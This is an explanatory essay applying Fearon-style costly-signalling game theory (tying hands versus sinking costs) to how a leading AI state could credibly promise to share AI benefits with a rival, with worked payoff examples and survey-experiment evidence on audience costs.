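# Tying hands and sinking costs: how a leading AI state could make a promise to share benefits credible

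## Benefit-sharing promises and the two kinds of costly signal

In international AI policy, benefit sharing means giving other states money, access to AI systems or other gains from advanced AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) find three motives behind calls for it: growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the strategic interests of the states that lead in AI, which in January 2025 were mainly the United States and China. Under the strategic motive, a state ahead in AI (the leader) offers a competing state (the rival) a share of what the technology will bring if the rival holds back, which might mean slowing its own AI programme, leaving the leader's data centres alone or, at the extreme, not going to war.

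Under this bargain, the rival has to hold back now, while it can still race, sabotage or attack. The leader has to share only later, when it has the advanced AI and the rival has the least power to insist on a share. In the worst case for the rival, the leader by then has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to get its way against all other states and to keep that position. It is uncertain whether AI can give any state such a lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the idea speculative, but they point out that fear of it could be enough to provoke the rival into preventive action, up to war, to stop the leader from becoming dominant. They discuss a promise by the United States not to use AI to threaten other states' survival. Their reasoning has to be extended to cover promises to share benefits, and some parts of it apply less well than others.

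### What a leader could share

Dennis and colleagues sort the options into three groups. A leader could share the resources for building AI, such as data, computing power, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It could share finished systems by offering applications, publishing a model outright, or providing an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without getting a copy of it. Or it could share money, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of the taxes they pay.

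These forms differ in how easily the leader can take them back. It can switch off an API in an afternoon, but it cannot recall a published model or cash that the recipient has already spent. A rival promised future API access therefore has to believe both that the leader will open the service and that it will keep the service open. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a powerful state could use sharing to press weaker ones into policies against their interests. A rival whose hospitals and ministries run on the leader's models benefits from them but also gives the leader a new means of pressure.

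Some transfers also change the balance of power between giver and recipient, such as unrestricted copies of the leader's best model, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the leader uses its systems. This is power sharing, and its boundary with benefit sharing is blurry, because a large enough gift of money can buy chips and weapons. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, draw a related distinction in moral philosophy. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they treat that claim as separate from any right to a say in governing it. A leader will normally prefer to share only benefits because that preserves its lead, but the lead would also let it stop sharing.

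### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make, can be true and still fail to persuade. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives an example from the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but German leaders knew that it would have had reason to say so even if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

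A bare promise to share has the same weakness, because honest and deceptive leaders would both make it. In game theory, a party's *type* is a characteristic that it knows about itself but the other party cannot observe. Here, the honest type intends to keep the promise, and the deceptive type intends to renege, or break the promise after others have relied on it, if it benefits from doing so.

A costly signal is an action or statement whose cost may lead the two types to behave differently. The standard example comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see which applicants are able, but if able people need less effort than others to earn a degree, some level of schooling may be worthwhile only for them. The diploma then reveals ability even if the courses taught nothing useful. This works only if the signal's cost falls as productivity rises (*Signaling and Screening*,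 LSE lecture notes, 2009).

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. When only able people take the degree, the result is a *separating equilibrium*, in which the types act differently and an employer can use the degree to tell them apart. If the degree were so easy to get that everyone took it, the result would be a *pooling equilibrium*, and the degree would tell an employer nothing about ability.

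Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this reasoning to foreign policy and distinguished two kinds of costly signal that a government can send.

- **Tying hands** creates a cost that the government suffers later, and only if it fails to follow through. Fearon's main case is audience costs, the punishment that a leader suffers for going back on a public commitment. He had domestic audiences in mind, though other states can punish too.
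- **Sinking costs** means paying now, whatever happens later. Fearon's example is mobilizing troops. In the definition that Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes from him, such actions "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing."

A president would tie their hands by announcing, before the legislature and the United Nations, that a tenth of the tax revenue from AI companies will go to other states from a fixed date. The announcement costs almost nothing, but if a later government stops the payments, voters and foreign governments may punish it. The leading state would sink costs if it paid fifty billion dollars this year into a fund that other states control, with no conditions and no way to get the money back. It would bear that cost whether or not it ever shared anything more.

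CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers some milder examples: public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands, and licensing requirements for AI algorithms as a sunk cost. It defines a costly signal in general as one that imposes a cost on the sender for backing down, which strictly fits only tying hands. This is an easy mistake because real actions usually mix the two. Mobilizing troops costs money at once, but it also improves the odds in a war and draws an audience that will notice a retreat. Quek repeats Fearon's warning that the categories are ideal types. He reduces them to two questions, when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. From these he derives two further mechanisms, installment costs (incurred later regardless) and reducible costs (incurred now but recovered by keeping one's word).

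Fearon's 1997 paper dealt mainly with signals of resolve, which a state uses to convince others that it would fight. A promise to share benefits is a signal of reassurance, meant to show that the leader's aims are compatible with the rival's. Fearon's definitions still apply with one adjustment, which Patell and Guest make for their own case: tying hands must leave the leader worse off for exploiting the rival, rather than for backing down as in Fearon's version.

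### Two reasons to disbelieve a promise

A rival may doubt the leader because it does not know what the leader intends. This is an information problem, which a good enough look inside the leader's government could in principle solve. Even a rival that knows the leader's present intentions may face a commitment problem, because it expects that the leader will later have good reason to renege. Fearon (1995) distinguishes the two problems and argues that preventive war arises from the commitment problem.

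His model makes the point without assuming that either state is malicious. The figures here are illustrative. Two states divide something worth 1 each year, and a gain next year counts for nine tenths of the same gain this year, so the whole stream is worth 10. If war came now, the rival would have an even chance of winning everything, but from next year its chance would drop to one in ten. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 1.

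Fighting now is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the rival. An even split every year would be worth 5, and the leader, which also wants to avoid the cost of a war, would prefer that split too. But from next year nothing obliges the leader to continue it. The leader will then offer just enough to keep a much weaker rival from fighting, and with these figures that is nothing at all (a tenth of 10, minus the cost of 1). The most that the leader can credibly give is the whole of this year's output, worth 1. Four is more than one, so the rival attacks, although both states can see a bargain that they would prefer. In general the rival attacks when

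δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning before and after its rise, c is the rival's cost of war, and δ is the weight on next year's gains.

In this model, both states fully understand each other's motives, which never change; only the leader's bargaining position does. Fearon adds that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it expects no invasion. A promise to share benefits is a promise about the terms of that later peace, so in one respect it is closer to Fearon's original problem than a promise not to destroy anyone. He suggests that Russian leaders before 1914 might have wished to promise that they would act moderately in the Balkans after their army had grown, but that such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing."

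Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that a large, rapid shift in the distribution of power is the mechanism behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. AI could produce such a shift if a small early lead compounds, a possibility that Patell and Guest take seriously. Powell also cautions that more openness may not prevent conflict. In 1938 British officials were unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went. By the late summer of 1939 they were much surer, and war came closer because they had learned that they faced someone they were unwilling to satisfy. A signal that separates honest leaders from deceptive ones therefore reassures the rival only when the leader turns out to be honest.

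Fearon's 1995 article mentions one way to reduce the commitment problem. A rising state can hand over some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let others take compensating territory. The AI equivalent is power sharing, which explains why a rival might insist on chips or model weights when the leader offers cash.

The political scientist Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, matches the two kinds of signal to the two problems, treating tying hands as a commitment device and sinking costs as a signal in the narrow sense. In her model, a state decides whether to join an institution, a partner then decides whether to cooperate, and a state that joined can renege at the last move. A strong enough penalty for reneging makes even an unreliable state prefer to cooperate, so the partner doesn't need to know its type. Often the penalty is weaker and restrains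 only reliable states. Both types then join, so the partner can't tell them apart by their membership.

An entry fee can solve this problem if it is more than an unreliable state could gain by joining and cheating, and less than a reliable state gains from cooperating. The fee keeps out states that would cheat, but it does not make cheating less tempting. The model assumes that weak penalties are common, and Martin cites research that supports this, which found that alliance members break their commitments in wartime about a quarter of the time.

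Sinking costs affects what the rival knows, while tying hands affects what the leader will later want. Fearon separates the two less sharply, since he treats both as signals, and a pledge that only an honest leader would dare to make also reveals the leader's type. Patell and Guest note that the overlap also runs the other way, because an action meant only to inform may put a reputation at stake and so change incentives. A rival can still use the distinction to assess any gesture by asking whether it would leave a deceptive leader with less reason to renege once dominant.

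### The bargain in numbers

Patell and Guest model the problem as a short game, which also fits promises to share benefits if the labels are changed. The leader knows whether it is sincere or deceptive and sends a signal. The rival sees the signal and either takes preventive action or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains its decisive advantage and then keeps or breaks its promise. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's payoff is 0 if the leader keeps its promise and −10 if the rival takes preventive action. If a deceptive leader breaks its promise, its payoff is 40 and the rival's is −100.

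| Outcome | Honest leader | Deceptive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival takes preventive action | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Rival waits, leader keeps the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival waits, leader reneges | 0 | 40 | −100 |

The zero for the honest leader in the last row comes from Patell and Guest, who assume that a restrained state gains nothing by exploiting its position. This assumption is stronger for a sharing promise, because any leader that stops paying saves money. To gain nothing by stopping, an honest leader has to value its word, or the goodwill that comes with keeping it, as highly as the share it gives away.

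In the original game, the rival's loss of 100 represents a threat to its survival. A rival that only missed out on some revenue would lose far less, and if it lost less than 10, preventive action would never be worthwhile, with or without a promise. The figure of 100 fits the serious case, in which a leader that stops sharing could also dictate everything else.

With these numbers, if the rival puts the chance of a broken promise at q, it loses 100q on average by waiting and 10 by acting, so it waits only if q is at most one in ten. Cheap talk will not persuade a sceptic to wait. Suppose the rival starts out 80 per cent sure that the leader is honest. Honest and dishonest leaders both make the promise, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. Its expected loss from waiting is still 20, so it acts. If the leader was honest, both sides lose 10 for no reason.

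Certainty about the leader's present intentions would not be enough either. Patell and Guest consider a restrained government that may turn aggressive before the decisive moment, through an election or a change of heart. The same limit applies, so a rival fully convinced that the leader is honest today still acts if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of such a turn. Smaller doubts can also add up. A rival that is 95 per cent sure of the leader's honesty and sees a 6 per cent risk of a later turn faces a total risk of about 10.7 per cent (5 plus 6 per cent of the remaining 95), which exceeds the limit even though neither doubt would alone.

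In the table, tying hands lowers only the payoff from reneging, while sinking costs lowers the payoffs from both reneging and keeping the promise. If the leader ties its hands with a penalty of 15, the deceptive type gets 25 from reneging instead of 40, and still gets 0 from keeping the promise. If the leader sinks 15 instead, the deceptive type gets 25 from reneging and −15 from keeping the promise. Reneging still leaves it 40 better off, so it is as tempted as before. The sunk 15 can therefore have an effect only by changing the rival's beliefs, and for that the honest leader must be more willing to sink it than the deceptive one.

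With these numbers, a deceptive leader instead has the stronger motive to win the rival's trust. That trust is worth 50 to a deceptive leader but 10 to an honest one, whose only gain is avoiding preventive action.

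## Fearon's model and what changes when the signal is a promise

Fearon's 1997 model deals with situations where an honest sender has more reason than a bluffer to want to be believed. A state that would really fight for a province usually values it more than a bluffing state does, so it will give up more to deter a challenger. When a leading state promises to share benefits, it has more reason to want to be believed if it doesn't intend to share, so some of the model's results about threats don't apply.

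### The game with a threat

Quek sets out the moves in the supplement to his article. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, such as a strip of territory. Each side knows how much it values the prize but not how much the other does.

1. The defender chooses a signal of size m, which may be zero, and the challenger sees it.
2. The challenger decides whether to challenge. If it does not, the defender keeps the prize and the game ends.
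3. After a challenge, the defender fights or backs down. If it backs down, the challenger takes the prize. If it fights, it wins with probability p, and each side bears its own cost of war.

With v for the value of the prize to the defender and c for its cost of war, the defender's payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Sunk costs | Tied hands |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | v − m | v |
| Challenge, defender backs down | −m | −m |
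| Challenge, defender fights | pv − c − m | pv − c |

A defender that sinks costs loses m whatever happens, while one that ties its hands loses m only if it backs down. Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has an even chance of winning and that its cost of war is 20. After sinking costs, its payoff is 0.5v − 20 − m if it fights and −m if it backs down. The m cancels out, so whatever the size of the signal, the defender fights only if the prize is worth more than 40 to it. After tying its hands, its payoff is 0.5v − 20 if it fights and −m if it backs down, so it fights if v is above 40 − 2m. A signal of 10 lowers the threshold from 40 to 20, and a signal of 20 lowers it to zero.

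### No bluffing, but a higher risk of war

Fearon's first result is that leaders never bluff in equilibrium. They do not take on a cost with either kind of signal and then give way to a challenge.

A sunk-cost signal deters bluffers by being too expensive for them to copy. Suppose one challenger in four cares enough about the prize to fight even a defender that is certain to resist. If a defender that values the prize at 40 convinces challengers that it will resist, it keeps the prize three times in four, which is worth 30 on average. In the fourth case it gets 0, before the cost of the signal, whether it fights or backs down. It will therefore spend up to 30 on the signal, and any defender that values the prize less would lose by spending that much. Spending more than 30 would be a waste, and spending less would let bluffers copy the signal and bring on more challenges, so defenders either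 spend exactly 30 or send no signal.

Tying hands makes a defender that would otherwise bluff willing to fight. Once it stands to lose 20 by backing down, it would rather fight, even over a prize of little value. It may still choose to tie its hands, because most challengers stay away and it then loses nothing by having sent the signal. If one challenger in four persists, tying hands is worthwhile for any defender that values the prize at more than about 6.

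Fearon's second result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. A defender that values the prize at 60 can expect 47.5 from tying its hands and 17.5 from sinking costs. One that values it at 20 can expect 12.5 from tying its hands, whereas in the game with sunk costs it sends no signal and loses the prize. But once it has tied its hands, that defender goes to war if the challenger persists, over a prize it would not otherwise have fought for. If defenders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the chance of war is 15 per cent with sunk costs and about 24 per cent with tied hands.

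The no-bluffing result holds only under some conditions. Slantchev's *Military Threats* explains that the game with sunk costs has other equilibria, in which defenders spend less on the signal and some of them are bluffing. These equilibria survive only if the challenger would read an unexpectedly large outlay as a sign of weakness, which would be strange, since a defender with little at stake would never spend more than the prize is worth to it. Ruling out that inference leaves only the equilibrium without bluffing, provided that some defenders value the prize enough to justify the larger outlay. If none do, some bluffing remains. Fearon was puzzled that the inference that prevents bluffing in his model does not always prevent it in real crises.

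A sunk cost too small to stop bluffing can still reduce the risk of war. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) works through a game in which a state gains 10 if its opponent gives way. If escalating costs a weak state 11, it would end up worse off even if the opponent gave way, so it never bluffs. If escalating costs it 7, it can still come out 3 ahead. In the equilibrium with occasional bluffing, it bluffs as often as it would if escalating cost nothing, but the opponent resists only 15 per cent of the time, down from 50 per cent. The probability of war falls in the same proportion. The opponent can resist less often because the cost of escalating helps keep the weak state from bluffing more.

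### Signals that do both

Troop mobilization fits neither column of the payoff table exactly, because it also improves the odds in a war. Fearon acknowledged this effect in a footnote but left it out of his model. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) includes it. In his model, when neither side gains by striking first, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the total forces mobilized. A state that matches its opponent has a 50 per cent chance, and one that mobilizes three times as much has a 75 per cent chance. For the defender in the example above, raising the chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent would lower the value at which it prefers to fight from 40 to about 27.

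This means bluffing is possible in equilibrium again, and keeping the peace may take larger forces than fighting would. Mobilization can also create a willingness to fight, whereas a pure sunk cost can only reveal one that already exists. The danger Slantchev finds is that each side may arm enough to prefer war to giving way, but not enough to make the other side back down.

A comparable signal for a promise to share would be spending that makes keeping the promise more attractive than breaking it. Undersea cables and data centres built for foreign users might qualify, because they would make it cheaper for the leader to share its AI services. But the leader could also use them to charge for what it had promised to give. The infrastructure could therefore be as useful to a leader that plans to break its promise as to one that plans to keep it, whereas a mobilized army is more useful to a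 state that means to fight than to one that is bluffing.

### From a threat to a promise

In Patell and Guest's game, the rival first decides whether to wait, and the leader then decides whether to keep its word. They describe this as an inverted version of Fearon's game. They run it with each of the four kinds of cost that Quek distinguished, and the versions differ only in where in the game the leader incurs the signal's cost, m.

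| Outcome | Tying hands | Sinking costs | Installment costs | Reducible costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival takes preventive action | – | m | – | m |
| Rival waits, leader keeps the promise | – | m | m | – |
| Rival waits, leader reneges | m | m | m | m |

Two modelling choices in the top row matter in practice. Installment costs fall due only after the rival has decided, so a leader that is attacked first never incurs them. But a leader that has put up a reducible cost loses it if the rival attacks, even if the leader was honest. If an honest leader doubts whether its signal will work, making a deposit therefore exposes it to a risk that tying its hands would not.

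The two games also differ in when the sender faces its hardest choice. If a threat succeeds, the challenger stays away and the defender never has to fight. But once a promise has persuaded the rival to wait, the leader has to keep it, just when the leader would gain most from breaking it.

The last move is also more dangerous for the defender than for the leader. A defender that fights may lose, and war harms it even if it wins. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage runs almost no risk by exploiting it, and Patell and Guest attribute the failure of sunk costs in their game to this difference. The contrast assumes that the advantage is decisive, and would be weaker for a leader that was merely ahead.

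### When the promise is to share

Extending Patell and Guest's game to benefit sharing requires reinterpreting its last move. A leader can keep a promise of restraint by doing nothing, but keeping a promise to share requires repeated action. Each year a legislature has to approve the money, or an agency has to keep a service open to foreign users. The leader could break such a promise without deciding to, through a budget dispute or neglect. It could also break it partially, by paying late or offering access only to last year's models, whereas the original game allows only a choice between exploiting and not exploiting.

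The single choice at the end of the game therefore has to become a series of choices, which affects how large a penalty must be. Suppose that sharing costs the leader 2 a year indefinitely, and that next year's gains again count for nine tenths of this year's. All the payments together then cost it 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20. After five years of payments, stopping would still save it 20, because the remaining payments would still go on indefinitely. If reneging brought a single penalty of 15 and nothing else held the leader back, it would stop at once. The same penalty would be enough to enforce a promise of up to thirteen annual payments, which together cost about 14.9 after discounting. A promise with an end date is therefore easier to enforce than an open-ended one, but it gives the rival nothing to rely on after the last payment.

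Repetition also has an advantage, because sharing can begin before the leader is dominant. The rival can then check whether the early benefits arrive and still respond if they do not. A promise not to exploit a decisive advantage cannot be tested this way, because the leader cannot break it until it has the advantage. But early sharing is weak evidence of the leader's intentions if a deceptive leader would also share, and a deceptive leader whose power is growing has good reason to.

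### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares the two situations. In coercive bargaining, states try to win concessions by exaggerating how far their aims conflict with the other side's, whereas in reassurance they try to avoid opposition by playing the conflict down. Yoder argues that reassurance arises only when the receiver is unsure of the sender's goals, has goals not too far from the sender's, and can protect itself in ways that hurt the sender. An AI leader would therefore have reason to reassure a rival only if that rival could still hurt it, for example by sabotaging its data centres.

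Growing power makes a state's threats more credible and its promises less credible. A rising state that is willing to fight today will be more willing once it is stronger, so the other side has no reason to expect its resolve to fade. A rising state that is not willing to fight does better to back down and wait than to risk an early war, which makes bluffing less likely. But a hostile rising state also has a reason to cooperate while it waits. If it shows its aims early, it invites opposition while it is still weak, whereas if it cooperates, it can keep growing and pursue those aims later. Friendly and hostile states therefore behave alike for as long as others can constrain them.

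Yoder's main example is China in the early 2000s. It had not yet tried to overturn much of the existing order, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have cooperated then, because cooperation let it avoid containment and sustain its economic growth. Uncertainty about China's intentions did not lead to preventive war, but it did lead the United States to hedge by competing with China. The argument applies less neatly to a leader such as the United States, which is already powerful, because its conduct is less constrained than a weak state's and so reveals more about its aims. But a decisive strategic advantage would remove constraints it faces now, and a rival cannot observe in advance how it would behave without them.

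Yoder's other main argument concerns what signals cost an honest sender. A state that ties its hands to a threat it means to carry out pays nothing. Even its sunk costs may bring something back, since weapons bought to show resolve are useful to a state that intends to fight. The signals that scholars usually propose for reassurance lack this advantage:

- A state that cuts its forces or passes up an easy expansion may leave itself weaker against third parties.
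- Arms control and trade are convincing only if they favour the receiver, since a hostile state would also accept terms that strengthened it. Such terms leave an honest sender exposed as well.
- Supporting international institutions costs money, and a friendly but weaker state may prefer to let a stronger one pay. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether a protectionist United States opposed its liberal economic order or was only leaving Britain to bear the cost.

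Public commitments do not avoid the problem entirely. Yoder considers the political scientist Andrew Kydd's proposal that leaders could bind themselves by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology. This would also restrain them in dealing with hostile third states, and that restraint could be dangerous even for a government with no hostile intentions towards the receiver.

Benefit sharing fits this argument only in part. Sending cash abroad does not weaken the leader's defences as disarmament would, so it is less risky for an honest leader. Handing over chips or model weights could weaken those defences, and so could cash that the recipient uses to buy them. The lower risk does not make cash a more convincing signal, because a deceptive leader can send it just as safely.

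A signal is less convincing if some honest leaders would not send it. The rival in the earlier example starts out 80 per cent sure that the leader is honest and will wait only if it sees at most a 10 per cent chance of a broken promise. If every honest leader would send the signal, the rival can wait if no more than four in nine deceptive leaders would copy it. If only half of the honest leaders would send it, the limit falls to two in nine.

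Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. He compares the signals that scholars have proposed, and says that how often states use each kind is an empirical question. He also names a further obstacle, doubt about which issue a gesture concerns. In formal models of shifting power, including his own, signals can still carry enough information to prevent full-scale preventive war between states with compatible aims. When the shift is large, those signals often cannot fully separate honest from hostile states, and costly conflict short of war may follow. This leaves room for Patell and Guest's more modest aim of raising the rival's confidence just enough to keep it from acting.

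The receiver can help by making deception less rewarding, and Yoder mentions two ways to do this. The receiver can withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does there once nothing holds it back. It can also apply limited containment whatever the other side says, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. A rival in AI might follow the second policy by keeping its own programme running at a reduced scale even after accepting the leader's promise. A deceptive leader would then gain less from the rival's trust, but an honest one would also get less in return for what it shared.

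## The case for tying hands: raising the price of breaking the promise

Tying its hands makes deception less rewarding for a leader, as a rival's hedging does, because the leader incurs a penalty if it breaks its promise. An honest leader expects never to incur the penalty, so it can accept a very large one. If the penalty is large enough, a deceptive leader will keep the promise too.

A small penalty looks suspicious. Yoder recalls Fearon's argument that a state making a threat it really means to carry out would take on the largest penalty it could, so a state that accepts only a small one appears weak. A leader that promised to share benefits but risked only embarrassment would raise the same doubt. But it might have an honest reason to limit the penalty, because a budget dispute could make it miss a payment. If it sees a 5 per cent chance of that, a penalty of 40 means an expected loss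 of 2, but a penalty of 400 means an expected loss of 20, which is more than the 10 it would lose from preventive action. An honest leader may therefore want a penalty that is large enough to deter a breach but not much larger.

### How large the penalty has to be

In the running example, a deceptive leader gains 40 by reneging, and preventive action lowers each side's payoff by 10. Patell and Guest solve the game by working backwards from the last move. The steps below use the example's figures, with m as the penalty.

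1. At the last move, keeping the promise is worth 0 to either type of leader. Reneging is worth −m to an honest leader and 40 − m to a deceptive one. The honest leader keeps its promise whatever the penalty, and the deceptive leader keeps it only if m is at least 40.
2. Before that, the rival decides whether to wait. If the leader has accepted a penalty of at least 40, the rival expects both types to keep the promise, so it waits. If the leader has accepted no penalty, the rival, which is only 80 per cent sure of its honesty, acts as before.
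3. At the start, a leader of either type gets −10 if it refuses the penalty and 0 if it accepts, so both accept.

In general, both types keep the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from reneging. In this pooling equilibrium, the rival is still only 80 per cent sure that the leader is honest, but it can wait because a deceptive leader would now treat it as an honest one would. Even the deceptive leader does better with its hands tied. The rival would otherwise have acted first, so the deceptive leader could never have collected the gain of 40 it gives up, and it avoids a loss of 10.

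A penalty of this size also gives some protection against a change of government, although Patell and Guest treat such a change as a threat to this equilibrium too. With their payoffs, a penalty of 40 deters a leader that becomes deceptive later as well as one that was deceptive from the start. The pledge fails only if the new government would gain more than 40 by breaking it or could escape the penalty.

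The penalty normally cannot make honest and deceptive leaders act differently. If only honest leaders accepted it, the rival would trust any leader that accepted and act against any that refused. A deceptive leader would get −10 by refusing and at least 0 by accepting, so it would accept too. Patell and Guest find one exception, in which a deceptive leader fears that the rival will catch up if it leaves its advantage unused. If this fear lowers its payoff by at least 10, and the penalty is at least 50, it can do no better by accepting than by fighting early. It may then refuse the penalty and reveal itself. The rival would learn which leaders are deceptive, but it would end up in conflict with all of them, or one leader in five in the example. A milder fear only raises the penalty needed for deterrence, so a fear that lowers the payoff by 5 raises the required penalty from 40 to 45. Promises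 to share may strengthen such fears, because access to the leader's AI could help the rival catch up.

The threshold of 40 also assumes that the rival knows what a deceptive leader would gain. Suppose instead that half of deceptive leaders would gain 60 and the other half 20. A penalty of 20 deters the second group, and the chance of a broken promise falls from 20 to 10 per cent, just low enough for the rival to wait. A moderate penalty can therefore be enough when the rival's doubts are moderate. But an uncertain penalty has to be larger. If a deceptive leader sees an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty must be 80 to offset a gain of 40.

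Patell and Guest think a promise not to threaten other states' survival may need a penalty far larger than ordinary audience costs. A promise to share may need a smaller one, because a leader that stopped paying and did nothing worse would save only the money, which came to 20 in the earlier example of payments of 2 a year. But if the leader also used its lead to dictate everything else, the larger penalty would be needed again.

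### Who would impose it

A public pledge is the easiest commitment to make, and it relies on voters to punish a breach by turning against the government. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reviews the theory and gives two reasons why voters might do so. They may think the leader has damaged the country's ability to make credible commitments, or they may see the breach as a sign of incompetence in foreign affairs. Either way, voters have to notice the breach and care about it more than about what the government gained from it.

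A statute adds courts, officials and legislators to those who could punish a broken promise. Legislators have their own motive to do so, since a president who ignores a law also ignores them. Patell and Guest's examples, drawn from laws on the use of force, show how easily a government can get around loose wording. United States law requires a president to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days, but in 2011 the State Department's legal adviser argued that the air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities". A 2014 war powers bill, which Congress never passed, would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by AI-enabled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

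A law on sharing would need similar care. If it promised "access to advanced models", a government could comply by offering a model two generations old. Legislators also cannot punish a breach they never hear about. Patell and Guest point out that exceptions to the reporting rules for covert action could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely, and they suggest tightening them. A stopped payment is hard to hide, but a slower or weaker service for foreign users might go unnoticed in Washington. The legislature can also repeal the law, though that takes time and requires a public vote.

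If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties can penalize it by withholding their side of the bargain or by imposing tariffs and sanctions. Punishing the state hurts them too, so each may prefer to leave it to others. Some evidence suggests that treaties help. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) cites Virginia Page Fortna's finding that peace lasts longer after wars when the cease-fire agreement is strong. Fortna attributed this partly to leaders having tied their hands, but did not test that explanation directly.

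A treaty can also make punishment the default. Patell and Guest give the example of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council that another was seriously failing to comply, and UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This design would suit a case where the leader and the rival are the United States and China, because both can veto Council resolutions. The leader could veto an ordinary proposal to punish it, but under the Iran design it would need a resolution to stop the punishment, which the rival could veto. Other states would still have to enforce the sanctions.

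Patell and Guest also consider a penalty that wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to impose it. A device could cut the power to the leader's military data centres if it detected that the leader had launched a first strike. They regard this as speculative and far outside what governments would now accept, partly because a rival might trigger the device by deception. For a sharing promise, a missed payment would be a simpler trigger than a first strike, but a government would still be reluctant to make its defences depend on a payment system.

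Damage to reputation is the most diffuse penalty. Other governments impose it by refusing to believe the leader's next promise, or by asking for more security before they cooperate. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, distinguish two ways a reputation for restraint can help. It can inform others about a state's character, which does not help with a commitment problem. It can also make reneging less attractive, if the state values the reputation enough to want to keep it. Only the second effect ties the leader's hands. Their example of a reputation for restraint is Bismarck's. He took no territory from Austria after defeating it, then bound Germany into a series of agreements. This helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for some decades, but his successors eventually undid his work.

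### Experiments on threats and promises

Researchers have tested audience costs mostly with survey experiments, in which people read slightly different versions of an invented crisis. In a 2007 study that became a model for later ones, the political scientist Michael Tomz compared how citizens judged a leader who stayed out of a crisis with how they judged one who threatened force and then backed down. The leader who backed down lost more approval, and that extra loss is the audience cost.

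Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, reversed this design by asking whether people in the threatened country expect the punishment. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,404 Americans about a foreign state that wanted the United States to leave a military base. In one version the state's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in the other the leader made no threat. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat. The drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. If this carried over to promises, China could tie its hands about as well as the United States could. But the study covered only threats, and Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian governments understand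 audience costs in the way the theory requires.

The evidence on promises is weaker. In 2015 Jack Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out of it. Quek found a similar effect in 2017 for a leader who broke a commitment to peace. Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs*, repeated the Levy experiment with new respondents in 2021. They again found that people punished a leader who backed out of a threat, but a president who broke a promise to stay out of a conflict had no less support than one who had acted consistently. Yoder uses this replication to challenge both earlier experiments, although it repeated only the first. He adds that both experiments dealt with short crises, in which a promise accompanies a threat, whereas a rising state has to reassure others for years.

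Cebul and colleagues studied how a state's past conduct affects whether others believe its assurances. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imagined crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu or Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and said it otherwise looked forward to peaceful relations. Some respondents read that China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, and the rest read that it had later demanded more from Vietnam. The researchers also varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region.

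A record of restraint raised belief in China's assurance by 0.34 on a five-point scale. It also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand, and it did not weaken belief in China's threat. Chinese military superiority lowered belief in the assurance by 0.18. The record helped about as much when China was stronger as when it was weaker, which is encouraging for a powerful leader that has kept its word. But China's superiority in the scenario was regional and well short of a decisive strategic advantage. Takei also points out that China behaved more aggressively in the version where it broke its deal, so some of the effect may come from the aggression.

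His own experiment separates the two. In May 2024 he asked 1,515 American adults about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. The build-up was the same for everyone, but half of the respondents also read that it departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. He then asked respondents how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

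| Effect of learning about the broken commitment | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in future commitments, four-point scale | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| Share likely to believe them | −18 points | −5 points (not statistically significant) |

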